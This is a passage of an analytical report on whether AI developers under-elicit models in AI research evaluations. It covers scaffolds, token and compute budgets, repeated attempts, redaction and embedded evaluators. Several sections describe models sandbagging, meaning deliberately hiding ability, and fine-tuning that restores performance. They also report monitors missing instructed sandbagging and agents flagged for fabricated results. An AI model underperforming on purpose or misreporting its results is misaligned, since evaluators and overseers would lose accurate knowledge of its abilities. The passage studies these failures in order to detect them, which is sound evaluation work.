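METR's in-depth assessment contains little direct evidence on under-elicitation. METR worked from records and interviews. According to Brinsa, it neither requested nor received the chance to use the unreleased models, so it couldn't try one on a research task with a better scaffold.

The index depends on elicitation because it combines benchmark scores. One explanation METR considered for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. If weak testing made them too low, some of the apparent acceleration came from better testing. Under-elicitation of the newest models would instead hide some of the real acceleration.

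In the interviews, one researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each would have taken a day or two to program, and that with AI's help they now test far more ideas. An embedded evaluator could test for under-elicitation by giving a sample of those ideas to an agent with the staff's scaffold and compute, then comparing the outcome with the model's score on the company's research tasks. Evaluators would learn more about under-elicitation from a dozen such comparisons than from a growth rate for the whole company.

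METR also had the dates on which models became available to most Anthropic employees. An evaluator can use these dates to check whether the company tested a model before or after its researchers began to rely on it.

### What readers lose through redaction

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

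Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its account of the facts. METR's own team did not fully agree on the conclusion. A reader who has only the index can defend any speedup from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz complains, so readers can't check METR's view that nothing obvious would stop the acceleration.

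Earlier redactions did less damage. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, staff member Lucas Sato listed what the public version left out: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of it affected the conclusions.

Companies are especially likely to keep details of elicitation out of published reports, because rivals would like to know a company's best scaffold and how much compute it gives its research agents. An evaluator could still publish a ratio. On Anthropic's kernel task, for example, readers know that the experimental scaffold more than doubled the best speedup, though they know almost nothing about the scaffold. Evaluators should get the company to agree to publish such figures before the results are in, when neither side knows whether they will be embarrassing.

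### Transcripts, helpful-only models and fine-tuning

Reading transcripts of failed runs is often the quickest way to spot a weak test. They show whether an agent ran out of time, misread a tool's output or gave up early, as Opus 4.8 did on the small-model training task. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another Claude model read transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or unhelpfulness, and a researcher then reviewed suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging, but Anthropic thought they could easily have missed a subtle case. An evaluator inside the company could draw a separate sample and read it without relying on the company's own model.

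If a helpful-only model scores much higher than the safeguarded version on the same task, refusals or other safeguards probably lowered the latter's score. Developers have good reason not to release the helpful-only model publicly, since it would also help with dangerous requests.

Neither check is enough if a model deliberately hides its ability without writing down its intention. Fine-tuning is more promising because it changes the model itself. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using models they had trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the full ability without the password, and training on one locked skill could unlock others. When the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning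 still often worked.

A later study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), made the test more realistic by hiding the sandbagging from the team looking for it. A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Reading the models' answers failed because a good imitation of a weaker model looks just like a weaker model. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

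That ambiguity matters less for under-elicitation. If a small amount of training raises the score a lot, and the company's staff could realistically do the same training, the original score was too low whatever the reason. Results from more extensive training are harder to interpret because the training may teach the model a new skill.

This method is hard to apply to AI R&D. An expert may need several days to demonstrate a research task, and Greenblatt and colleagues warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for instance when a model's hidden ability exceeds the demonstrators' own. Both studies also used models that researchers had made to underperform, so they don't show how well training would work on a model that had learned to underperform by itself. Still, OpenAI's monitors missed most of GPT-6 Astra's instructed sandbagging in 2026, which is a good reason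 to want a second check. Companies could run the training on their own machines, without handing over a model's weights, while evaluators chose the task and watched the results.

### Who decides what the evaluators may publish

Until recently, the companies had nearly complete control over publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. OpenAI could legally have blocked any of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. It still warned the public not to rely on the evaluation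 as robust formal oversight.

Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026, six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, though it is not yet clear how narrow these will be in practice. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR's study of research speed began two months before the announcement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it.

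OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. The scope matters for detecting under-elicitation because an assessor whose agreement covers only monitoring might never see how the research tests work. A delay can also make a finding useless if the company's researchers already rely on the model.

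### Whether access leads to evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, an article published by the Washington think tank Brookings in September 2026, sums up the main objection to relying on insiders in its title. A company can give evaluators access to its offices and systems and still leave the public with only their opinion to judge. For under-elicitation, access would be useful if it produced a list of settings, a sample of failed runs, or a second score from a stronger test.

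*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, readers will also find it hard to tell a competent investigator from an overly friendly one. Cotra thinks many of the companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence. OpenAI's statement that it tried a variety of elicitation methods is a good example, because an auditor could easily confirm it without learning whether any of the methods were strong enough.

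Evaluators may also have reasons to be friendly to the companies they evaluate. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free tokens. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but evaluators that meet these criteria still need to stay on good terms with the people who grant access. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports and produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

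In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no when it summarized its staff survey, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate R&D before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone.

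Companies may not act on what evaluators find, even when the evidence is good. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Casper, Singh and colleagues examined 449 outside evaluation reports. They identified 179 findings of significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) they found no specific and proportionate public response that the company attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some problems quietly, so the true rate of neglect could be much lower, but outsiders can't tell. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. If an embedded evaluator discovers that a research test was too weak, the company should have to repeat it at stronger settings before relying on the score.

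## How much scaffolds, compute and attempts change a score

Publishing settings, rerunning tests and putting evaluators inside companies are worth the effort only if a different setup would noticeably change the score. If current models do about equally well in any decent scaffold with any reasonable budget, a system card that omits the scaffold and budget does little harm. Researchers measured how setup affects scores several times in 2026, but more often on hacking, software and general questions than on AI research.

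### Token budgets in hacking and software

AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes some of the broadest experiments on token budgets. In the institute's suite of narrow cyber tasks, agents solved about 8% only after using more than 10 million tokens, and some solutions took up to 50 million. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as failures. On two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

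The effect looks larger when AISI converts the cyber results into time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase, or 2.8 doublings, would take about 13 months.

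Newer models gained the most from extra tokens, so a small token budget also understates the progress from one model to the next. AISI's trend line for the best models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

These comparisons may exaggerate the effect somewhat. AISI estimated the low-budget horizons by cutting off its records at a given number of tokens and counting anything the agent had not yet solved as a failure. An agent told it had only 2.5 million tokens might have worked faster or taken fewer detours. The same caution applies to Prime Intellect's speedrun scores after 24 hours, because its agents had no one-day deadline.

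The 25% improvement on software also depends on the starting point of 1 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares AISI's large budgets with those typical of published evaluations. The study ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using one simple scaffold that summarized old messages so that the agents could keep working. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the typical budget, or the top of the range where published budgets vary.

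| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
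| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On the software benchmarks, a tester who already uses a generous token budget would gain little from a larger one. But published TerminalBench budgets go as low as about 0.9 million tokens, and a tester with a budget that small would gain much more by raising it. The gains in mathematics are uncertain, partly because the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems.

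On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens, even though the study allowed them 10 million. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. Most AI R&D tests let an agent check its work. On a speedrun, for example, it can measure the loss after every change. This is a reason to expect larger gains on these tests than on medical questions, but AISI has not tested it.

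Cost is a weak reason for a large company to use a small token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The total grows with many tasks and repeated runs, and reaching the limit of a model's ability is also expensive, because each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. But a large developer that needs to rule out a dangerous ability can afford a few hundred runs at that price.

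### Experiment budgets in AI research

On AI research tasks, GPUs can cost much more than tokens, so experiment compute is the more important limit. *FrontierML*, a benchmark that Induction Labs published in October 2026, varies this compute directly. According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026), each agent has 12 hours on an ordinary processor and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on compute and data. The benchmark has 21 long tasks in six areas, scored with held-out tests. In 28% of runs, agents trained a model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one.

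Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 with a budget of $10, 52.4 with $50 and 58.8 with $200. Each doubling of the budget added about 3.0 points between $10 and $50 and 3.2 points between $50 and $200, so there is no sign that the gains were shrinking. An evaluator who stopped at $200 would not have found the model's limit, and $200 is far less than an AI company could spend on a research project.

The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro gained much less, rising from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200. The gap between it and Opus 5.5 grew from 19.9 points to 29.2. As in AISI's cyber tests, the stronger model made better use of the extra resources. But the budget pays for data as well as compute, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

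In the speedrun, too, a one-day limit would have hidden about half of Claude Fable 5's eventual progress. Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam* reports that different models do better over different lengths of time on its open-ended machine-learning problems. A developer that tests for only a few hours may therefore get the ranking of its models wrong as well as their scores.

In Owen and Bye's test, which called for a new idea and not just small improvements, the best agent achieved only 15% of the human method's gain despite a large budget. More compute probably helps less with such tasks, but a single task with a single budget can't show how much less.

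### A scaffold that more than tripled a research score

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on scaffolds for AI research. A run succeeds if the agent beats the result of a published machine-learning paper. The benchmark uses 48 papers with usable code, and gives the agent the paper, its code and data, one H100 and up to 100 million tokens.

Moukpe and colleagues tested two 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, in two scaffolds. Modular is a fairly standard agent adapted from METR's work on RE-Bench. ARG, which the researchers built themselves, explores several possible solutions in parallel, goes back when one fails, and analyzes its mistakes. They also tried two ways of dividing 24 hours among the runs.

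| Model and scaffold | Success rate in four 6-hour runs | Success rate in two 12-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% |

In the six-hour runs, switching from Modular to the new ARG scaffold raised GPT-5's success rate 3.6-fold. GPT-5 also used slightly fewer tokens with ARG (10.3 million against 11.2 million) and finished in 2.4 hours on average instead of 4.2, so extra resources don't explain the gain.

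Changing the scaffold also reversed the models' ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better than GPT-5 with Modular, but with ARG, GPT-5 did slightly better in the shorter runs and much better in the longer ones. A developer that had tested GPT-5 only with Modular could easily have concluded that it was bad at this kind of work.

Cheating explains at most part of the difference. Moukpe and colleagues flagged 10.9% of GPT-5's six-hour runs with Modular for problems such as made-up results, and none of its runs with ARG. Even if every flagged run had succeeded honestly, Modular would have reached only 20.3%.

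There are better reasons for caution. ARG's inventors ran the comparison, and they adjusted some of ARG's settings, such as the number of iterations, to suit the task. This is fair as elicitation, because a company's researchers would do the same in their own work, but the result may not carry over to new tasks. Moukpe and colleagues also didn't remove parts of ARG one at a time to see which helped. And the average improvement depends heavily on a few tasks. In every configuration, the five tasks that improved most accounted for at least 58% of the total improvement.

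Claude Sonnet 4 benefited much less. ARG raised its success rate by 5.7 percentage points in the shorter runs and lowered it by 3.1 points in the longer ones. The agent had 12 hours in the longer runs but stopped after 0.8 hours on average, so a longer time limit probably could not have helped it.

Earlier results also suggest that a scaffold can raise a score a lot if it suits the task. *MLE-bench* (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in three scaffolds on machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The model won the most medals with AIDE, a scaffold built for such competitions. On Anthropic's kernel task, an experimental scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's best speedup. In both cases the agent could measure its results, so a scaffold that helped it search more systematically had a good chance of improving them.

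### Mixed results for scaffolds in other fields

Outside AI research, the evidence is more divided. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The first scaffold, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The second combines a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third writes a full plan before carrying it out.

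On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The prediction held among Anthropic's three models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where the most capable, Opus 4.7, had the largest gap.

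The scaffold's structure probably doesn't account for all 28 points. ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a different way of using the web. Faulty responses from Anthropic's API also interrupted many runs. If those runs are counted as failures instead of being left out, the gap for Opus 4.7 falls to 14 points. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, so the planner may have been making up for reasoning that the models would normally do themselves.

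The two scaffolds that had the same tools allow a cleaner comparison. On the harder questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater, and 86.0% with the scaffold that wrote a full plan first. The interface problem didn't affect Gemini, so structure alone may raise a score by about 11 points. That is less than 28 points, but enough to move a model across a threshold.

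METR found much smaller effects on software tasks. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) tests whether METR's general-purpose scaffolds are worse, as critics had suggested, than Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. METR ran the test with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, then resampled the results many times and counted how often each scaffold did better. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe in only 14.5%.

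METR also checked whether Claude Code needed more than the 8 million tokens METR had allowed. Raising the limit to 32 million hardly changed the preliminary time horizon. This fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that increasing token budgets beyond typical levels brought small gains on software tasks.

But METR's comparison doesn't rule out a moderate difference, because a noisy measure can fail to favor either scaffold even when one is noticeably better. METR thought its versions of Claude Code and Codex were still rough, and that agents might do moderately better with extra prompts telling them not to give up early. It also noted that both products are designed for a human to check in on the work. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 with Codex offered to do more, though there was no user to reply.

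METR's finding is compatible with the *DeltaML-Bench* results. METR compared good general scaffolds with each other, while ARG is a search program for the kind of task on which Moukpe and colleagues tested it. Switching from one popular coding agent to another may change a score very little, so a developer can reasonably use either. The larger risk for a rule-out claim is that the company's researchers have, or could quickly build, something more specialized for AI research.

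### One long run or several short ones

Extra attempts raised scores considerably in the older AI R&D benchmarks. In *MLE-bench*, OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt, and in 34.1% with the best of eight. If every attempt had an independent 16.9% chance of a medal, whatever the competition, eight attempts would have won medals in about 77% of competitions. The actual figure was much lower, which shows that some competitions were beyond the model's reach however often it tried.

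Testers can also split a fixed amount of time into one long attempt or several short ones. *RE-Bench* did this to compare agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven research engineering tasks. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. But the experts made better use of extra time, narrowly beating the agents when both had eight hours and scoring twice as high when both had 32 hours, spread over several attempts. Restarting was a good use of time because agents in 2024 gained so little from a long run.

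Newer agents get more out of a long run. In *DeltaML-Bench*, GPT-5 with ARG succeeded in 33.9% of the six-hour runs and 49.0% of the 12-hour runs. But when each task got 24 hours in total, four six-hour runs produced at least one success on 30 tasks (62.5%), while two 12-hour runs did so on 27 (56.2%). So the better way to divide the 24 hours depends on whether the tester reports the average run or the best one. Some of the difference between the six-hour and 12-hour runs may be chance, since the agent used only 3.4 of its 12 hours on average.

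McFadyen and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models, dividing the same total number of tokens among one, two, five or ten runs. On average, ten short runs did better than one long run on all five benchmarks, but the gain was small on tasks that need long work with tools. It was 2.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 6.3 on TerminalBench, compared with 18.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models only answer questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better only when the total was at least 23 million tokens. With fewer tokens, each run was too short to make progress.

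On every benchmark, splitting the budget into several runs helped newer models less than older ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse in ten short runs than in one long one. A developer that makes many attempts, as Anthropic did with its 30 trials per task, can therefore still underestimate a model if each run is too short.

McFadyen and colleagues also allowed repeated attempts within these long runs. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, the success rate rose by 14.4 points between the first answer and the last. This scoring method overstates performance if nobody can tell which answer is correct. It is more reasonable for a speedrun, where the agent can time each version of its script and keep the fastest, as long as it repeats the timing often enough to rule out luck.

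*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that, across ten models, longer runs stopped helping after a certain point. Extra parallel attempts were also of limited use, because the agents often produced a good answer but couldn't pick it out. A tester with a reliable scoring program doesn't have this problem. But when people have to judge the results, as with a research paper, best-of-k scores can overstate what a user would get.

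Even a strong agent can reach a point where starting again is better than continuing. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo, the rating system used in chess. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, which are also the odds that the best of ten independent attempts beats a single attempt. Fresh starts are therefore worth 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. All four systems kept improving up to the largest budgets, but by then their overall ratings were rising by less than 400 points per tenfold increase. A tester who can reliably identify the best result would then gain more from new attempts than from longer ones.

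A weak test can therefore stop every attempt too soon, or use its whole budget on one long attempt that is no longer making progress. The point at which starting a new attempt becomes more useful than continuing the current one depends on the model and the task, and a developer can find it only by trying both. Using a better-known scaffold may not remove the need for several attempts. *ResearchGym* tried Claude Code and Codex and found a similar gap between occasional good results and usual ones.

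### The argument that training has already done the work

The best evidence that elicitation adds little comes from a 2024 METR study, which first tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks in a basic scaffold. OpenAI's post-training between the raw model and the June 2023 release raised the success rate from 5% to 30% (26 percentage points before rounding). METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the success rate by another 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

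METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once the developer has trained the model well for such work. It also found that two popular open-source agents of the time did noticeably worse than its own basic scaffold with the same model, so a bad setup could easily lower a score. If it is generally hard to gain much from a more elaborate setup, a competent developer's score is unlikely to be far below what the model can achieve.

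The argument may be stronger now, because developers use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that a program can score. This training makes successful behavior more likely. A model trained this way to write, run and debug code should already be able to plan, test its work and recover from mistakes, which often required a scaffold in the past. A program can also score AI R&D tests such as speedruns, so the developer's training may have brought out most of the ability before the evaluation starts.

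Several of the newer findings fit this account and suggest that newer models do some of what testers used to do for them. Claude Opus 4.5 did as well in a simple loop as in Claude Code, GPT-5.5's score on GAIA hardly depended on the scaffold, and newer models gained less from restarts.

METR's 2024 study is weak evidence about AI research. Only one of its 195 tasks involved AI R&D, and it counted for 1% of the result. METR couldn't change the model's weights freely, left out some obvious techniques, and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. The study measured a gain of 8 points, but its error bars were wide enough to include a gain of around 16.

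The study's agents had also stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, whereas AISI's cyber agents in 2026 were still solving new tasks at 50 million. AISI and Irregular saw these gains from larger budgets in models released from November 2025 onward. With earlier models, extra budget rarely helped much because agents lost track of their work or couldn't recover from failures. METR's conclusion was reasonable for GPT-4, but developers have since trained away many of these weaknesses.

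The budget still matters when a model has been trained with reinforcement learning. This training can teach a model to work productively for days, an ability that a five-hour test will not show, so a short test may miss more as the training improves. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually pulled further ahead at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. Reinforcement learning is a good reason to worry less about clever prompts, and possibly about the number of attempts, but not about time, tokens or GPUs.

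It is also weaker when a model's training differs from the test. A model that practiced mostly on tasks that take a few hours, or with one set of tools, may do less well when an evaluator gives it a week or an unfamiliar scaffold. Developers rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to check this. Owen and Bye's results suggest that current models find it harder to invent a method than to tune one. Better elicitation may therefore raise scores more on inventing methods, or the models may simply lack that ability.

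Current evidence suggests these effects are large enough for incomplete reporting to mislead readers. A bigger budget raised Claude Opus 5.5's *FrontierML* score by 13 points, and a better scaffold more than tripled GPT-5's success rate on published research problems. The small effects come mostly from software benchmarks where testers already used large budgets and competent scaffolds. If a system card doesn't report budgets and scaffolds, readers can't tell whether its AI R&D tests used equally good ones.

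### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Most existing studies change only one or two settings, use older models, or test something other than AI research. *DeltaML-Bench* comes close to what is needed, but it changed the length and number of runs together, so Moukpe and colleagues couldn't tell which mattered. They recommend that future work separate the effects of run length, restarts and search depth.

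A better experiment would use the developers' own AI R&D tests, especially those on which a model scored below the threshold. For each of several current models, the testers would combine two scaffolds (the one in the system card and the best one the company's researchers use) with three budgets (the original, four times the original and sixteen times the original). Ten runs of each combination would come to 60 runs per model and task. The testers would score each run separately, so they could calculate the average and the best of any smaller number of runs without doing more.

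Developers should vary tokens and experiment compute separately on at least one task, since an agent short of GPUs can't make up for it by thinking longer. They should tell agents their real limits instead of truncating the records of longer runs afterward. At least one task should require a new idea, because nearly all the large gains so far come from tasks where an agent can improve its result in small steps.

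If the strongest setup raised most scores by only a few percent, and scores had levelled off by the original budget, developers could make a good case that their ordinary tests are strong enough. Readers could then accept a system card with few details. If scores often doubled, or models crossed thresholds they had previously failed to reach, readers would have little reason to trust any low score reported without its settings.

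The effects of scaffolds, compute and attempts on a score could differ between companies and might change over time, because newer models have responded differently to all three. A developer would need to measure these effects again with each major model, at least in a small experiment. AISI is trying to reduce the compute this takes by predicting the results of long runs from short ones. That would help most with AI R&D evaluations, where a single serious run can take a week on eight GPUs.

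## What a reader can infer from published settings alone

When a developer publishes its settings, readers can compare them with the score and look for signs of a weak test without running the model. This takes only a few numbers and some arithmetic, but the numbers are often missing. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources, including system cards and leaderboards, for the benchmarks they studied. Of these, 69% omitted the token budget, 77% the time limit and 56% the number of runs per task.

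### What more attempts would have achieved

Suppose a model succeeded in c of n runs on one task, and a reader wants to know how often it would succeed with k attempts. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n runs, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only failures. The chance that a random choice includes at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If one of ten runs succeeds, pass@1 is 10%. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, 126 leave out the successful one, so pass@5 is 50%. Readers can calculate this pass@5 themselves even if a developer reports only pass@1 and the number of runs.

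The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which also warns that one shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. The shortcut is to put the observed rate, here 10%, into 1 − (1 − p)^5, which gives 41%.

According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that n is reasonably large compared with k. Ten runs are few for estimating pass@5. If the one successful run had failed, the estimate would have been zero instead of 50%.

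The reader also needs the counts for each task, because an average over several tasks can mislead. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with two imaginary sets of three tasks. One set has success rates of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, which average 53%. The other has rates of 5%, 10% and 25%, which average 13%. With 20 attempts at each task, the average chance of solving a task at least once is 84% in the second set but only 67% in the first, because one of the first set's tasks is nearly impossible.

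### What a series of failures rules out

If a model's true success rate is p, it fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate compatible with n failures at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the value of p that makes this probability 5%.

| Runs, all failures | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of a success in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
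| 4 | 53% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

Four failures are only weak evidence that an agent cannot do a task. Anthropic ran 30 trials per task for Claude Opus 4.6, but even 30 failures would not rule out a success rate high enough that a researcher who launches ten copies of the agent will usually get at least one success. That rate is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero.

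A developer may also stop a test early to save money. AISI built a tool that ends an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. But AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, because one rare success can be what the test is meant to find. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. For the same reason, a reader should be wary of a rule-out claim based on a test that ended after a handful of failures.

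More runs don't make up for a token budget that is too small. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) reports that successful runs on the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. If the cap is well below what a success needs, 300 runs will probably all fail, and the reported success rate will be very low and apply only to runs within that cap.

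### Whether anyone could pick out the best attempt

A high best-of-k score is evidence of a useful ability only if the agent or its user can tell which attempt is best. On a speedrun, for example, they can time each attempt.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organize scattered information. Using the answer key to choose the best of three runs raised the average score by 4.5 points. Combining the runs without the key used three times as many tokens and changed the score by −0.2 points (by consensus) or +0.5 (by majority vote), so most of the gain was available only to someone who already had the answers.

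An agent can also find a correct answer and then abandon it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only an agent's first or last answer instead of its best one, the success rate fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest in medicine, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The rate did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models kept correct solutions once they found them.

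A reader should check how the developer chose the winning attempt and whether a researcher could choose the same way. The answer to the second question can change. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model could do much of the choosing on some benchmarks. A company may also have better ways to judge research results than outsiders know about.

### Whether the budget left room for success

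AISI found that the longer a task takes a skilled human, the more tokens an agent needs. As a rough guide, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A reader who knows how long a task takes a human can use this to estimate whether an agent could have finished it within the token cap.

These figures don't fit well with AISI's formula for them, a power law in which tokens grow in proportion to human time raised to an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. For tokens to grow a thousandfold between a minute and an hour, a 60-fold increase in time, the exponent would have to be about 1.7. Between an hour and a 40-hour week, it would have to be about 1.9. With AISI's exponents, if an hour-long task takes 1 million tokens, a week's work takes 13 to 40 million, not billions.

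The technical paper by McFadyen and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it omits the fit, which AISI says it will publish later. AISI's examples support different answers. One simulated cyberattack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. This is close to what an exponent of 1 would predict. On MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing software, a model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken a human weeks, which is closer to the round figures.

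Until AISI publishes the fit, readers can use the estimate most favorable to the developer. If a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens, the lower exponent implies that a task that takes a human h hours needs at least h^0.7 million, or about 4.3 million for eight hours and 13 million for forty. A token cap below this estimate was probably too low. METR (2026) notes that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives human times, such as 8 or 40 hours, for its AI R&D tasks, so readers could make this comparison if they also had the token budget.

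A cap above AISI's figure doesn't prove that the budget was large enough. AISI used the smallest budget with which any model it examined succeeded, and most runs need more. It fitted the relation to 78 cyber and 211 software tasks, so the relation may not hold for research. AISI also expects the relation to shift as models become more efficient.

Even within software, the time a task would take a human is only a rough guide to how many tokens an agent will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared token use on 500 programming tasks with experts' estimates of how long each would take a human. The correlation was modest (a Kendall coefficient of 0.32, where 1 would mean the same ranking). About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The human times can also be wrong. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence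 Explosion* (2026) explains that METR's estimates are too short because they include only people who completed the task.

For AI research, tokens are only part of the budget. METR recommends counting all costs, including the cost of experiments. A reader can calculate how many experiments the agent could run by dividing the GPU-hours allowed by the GPU-hours each experiment takes. In OpenAI's five-hour post-training test, an agent whose training runs take an hour each can complete at most five, however many tokens it has. But this calculation can't show how many experiments a good researcher would have needed.

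### Whether the score was still rising

If a capability curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is a lower bound, because a larger budget would probably have raised it. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve by comparing the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

slope = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2).

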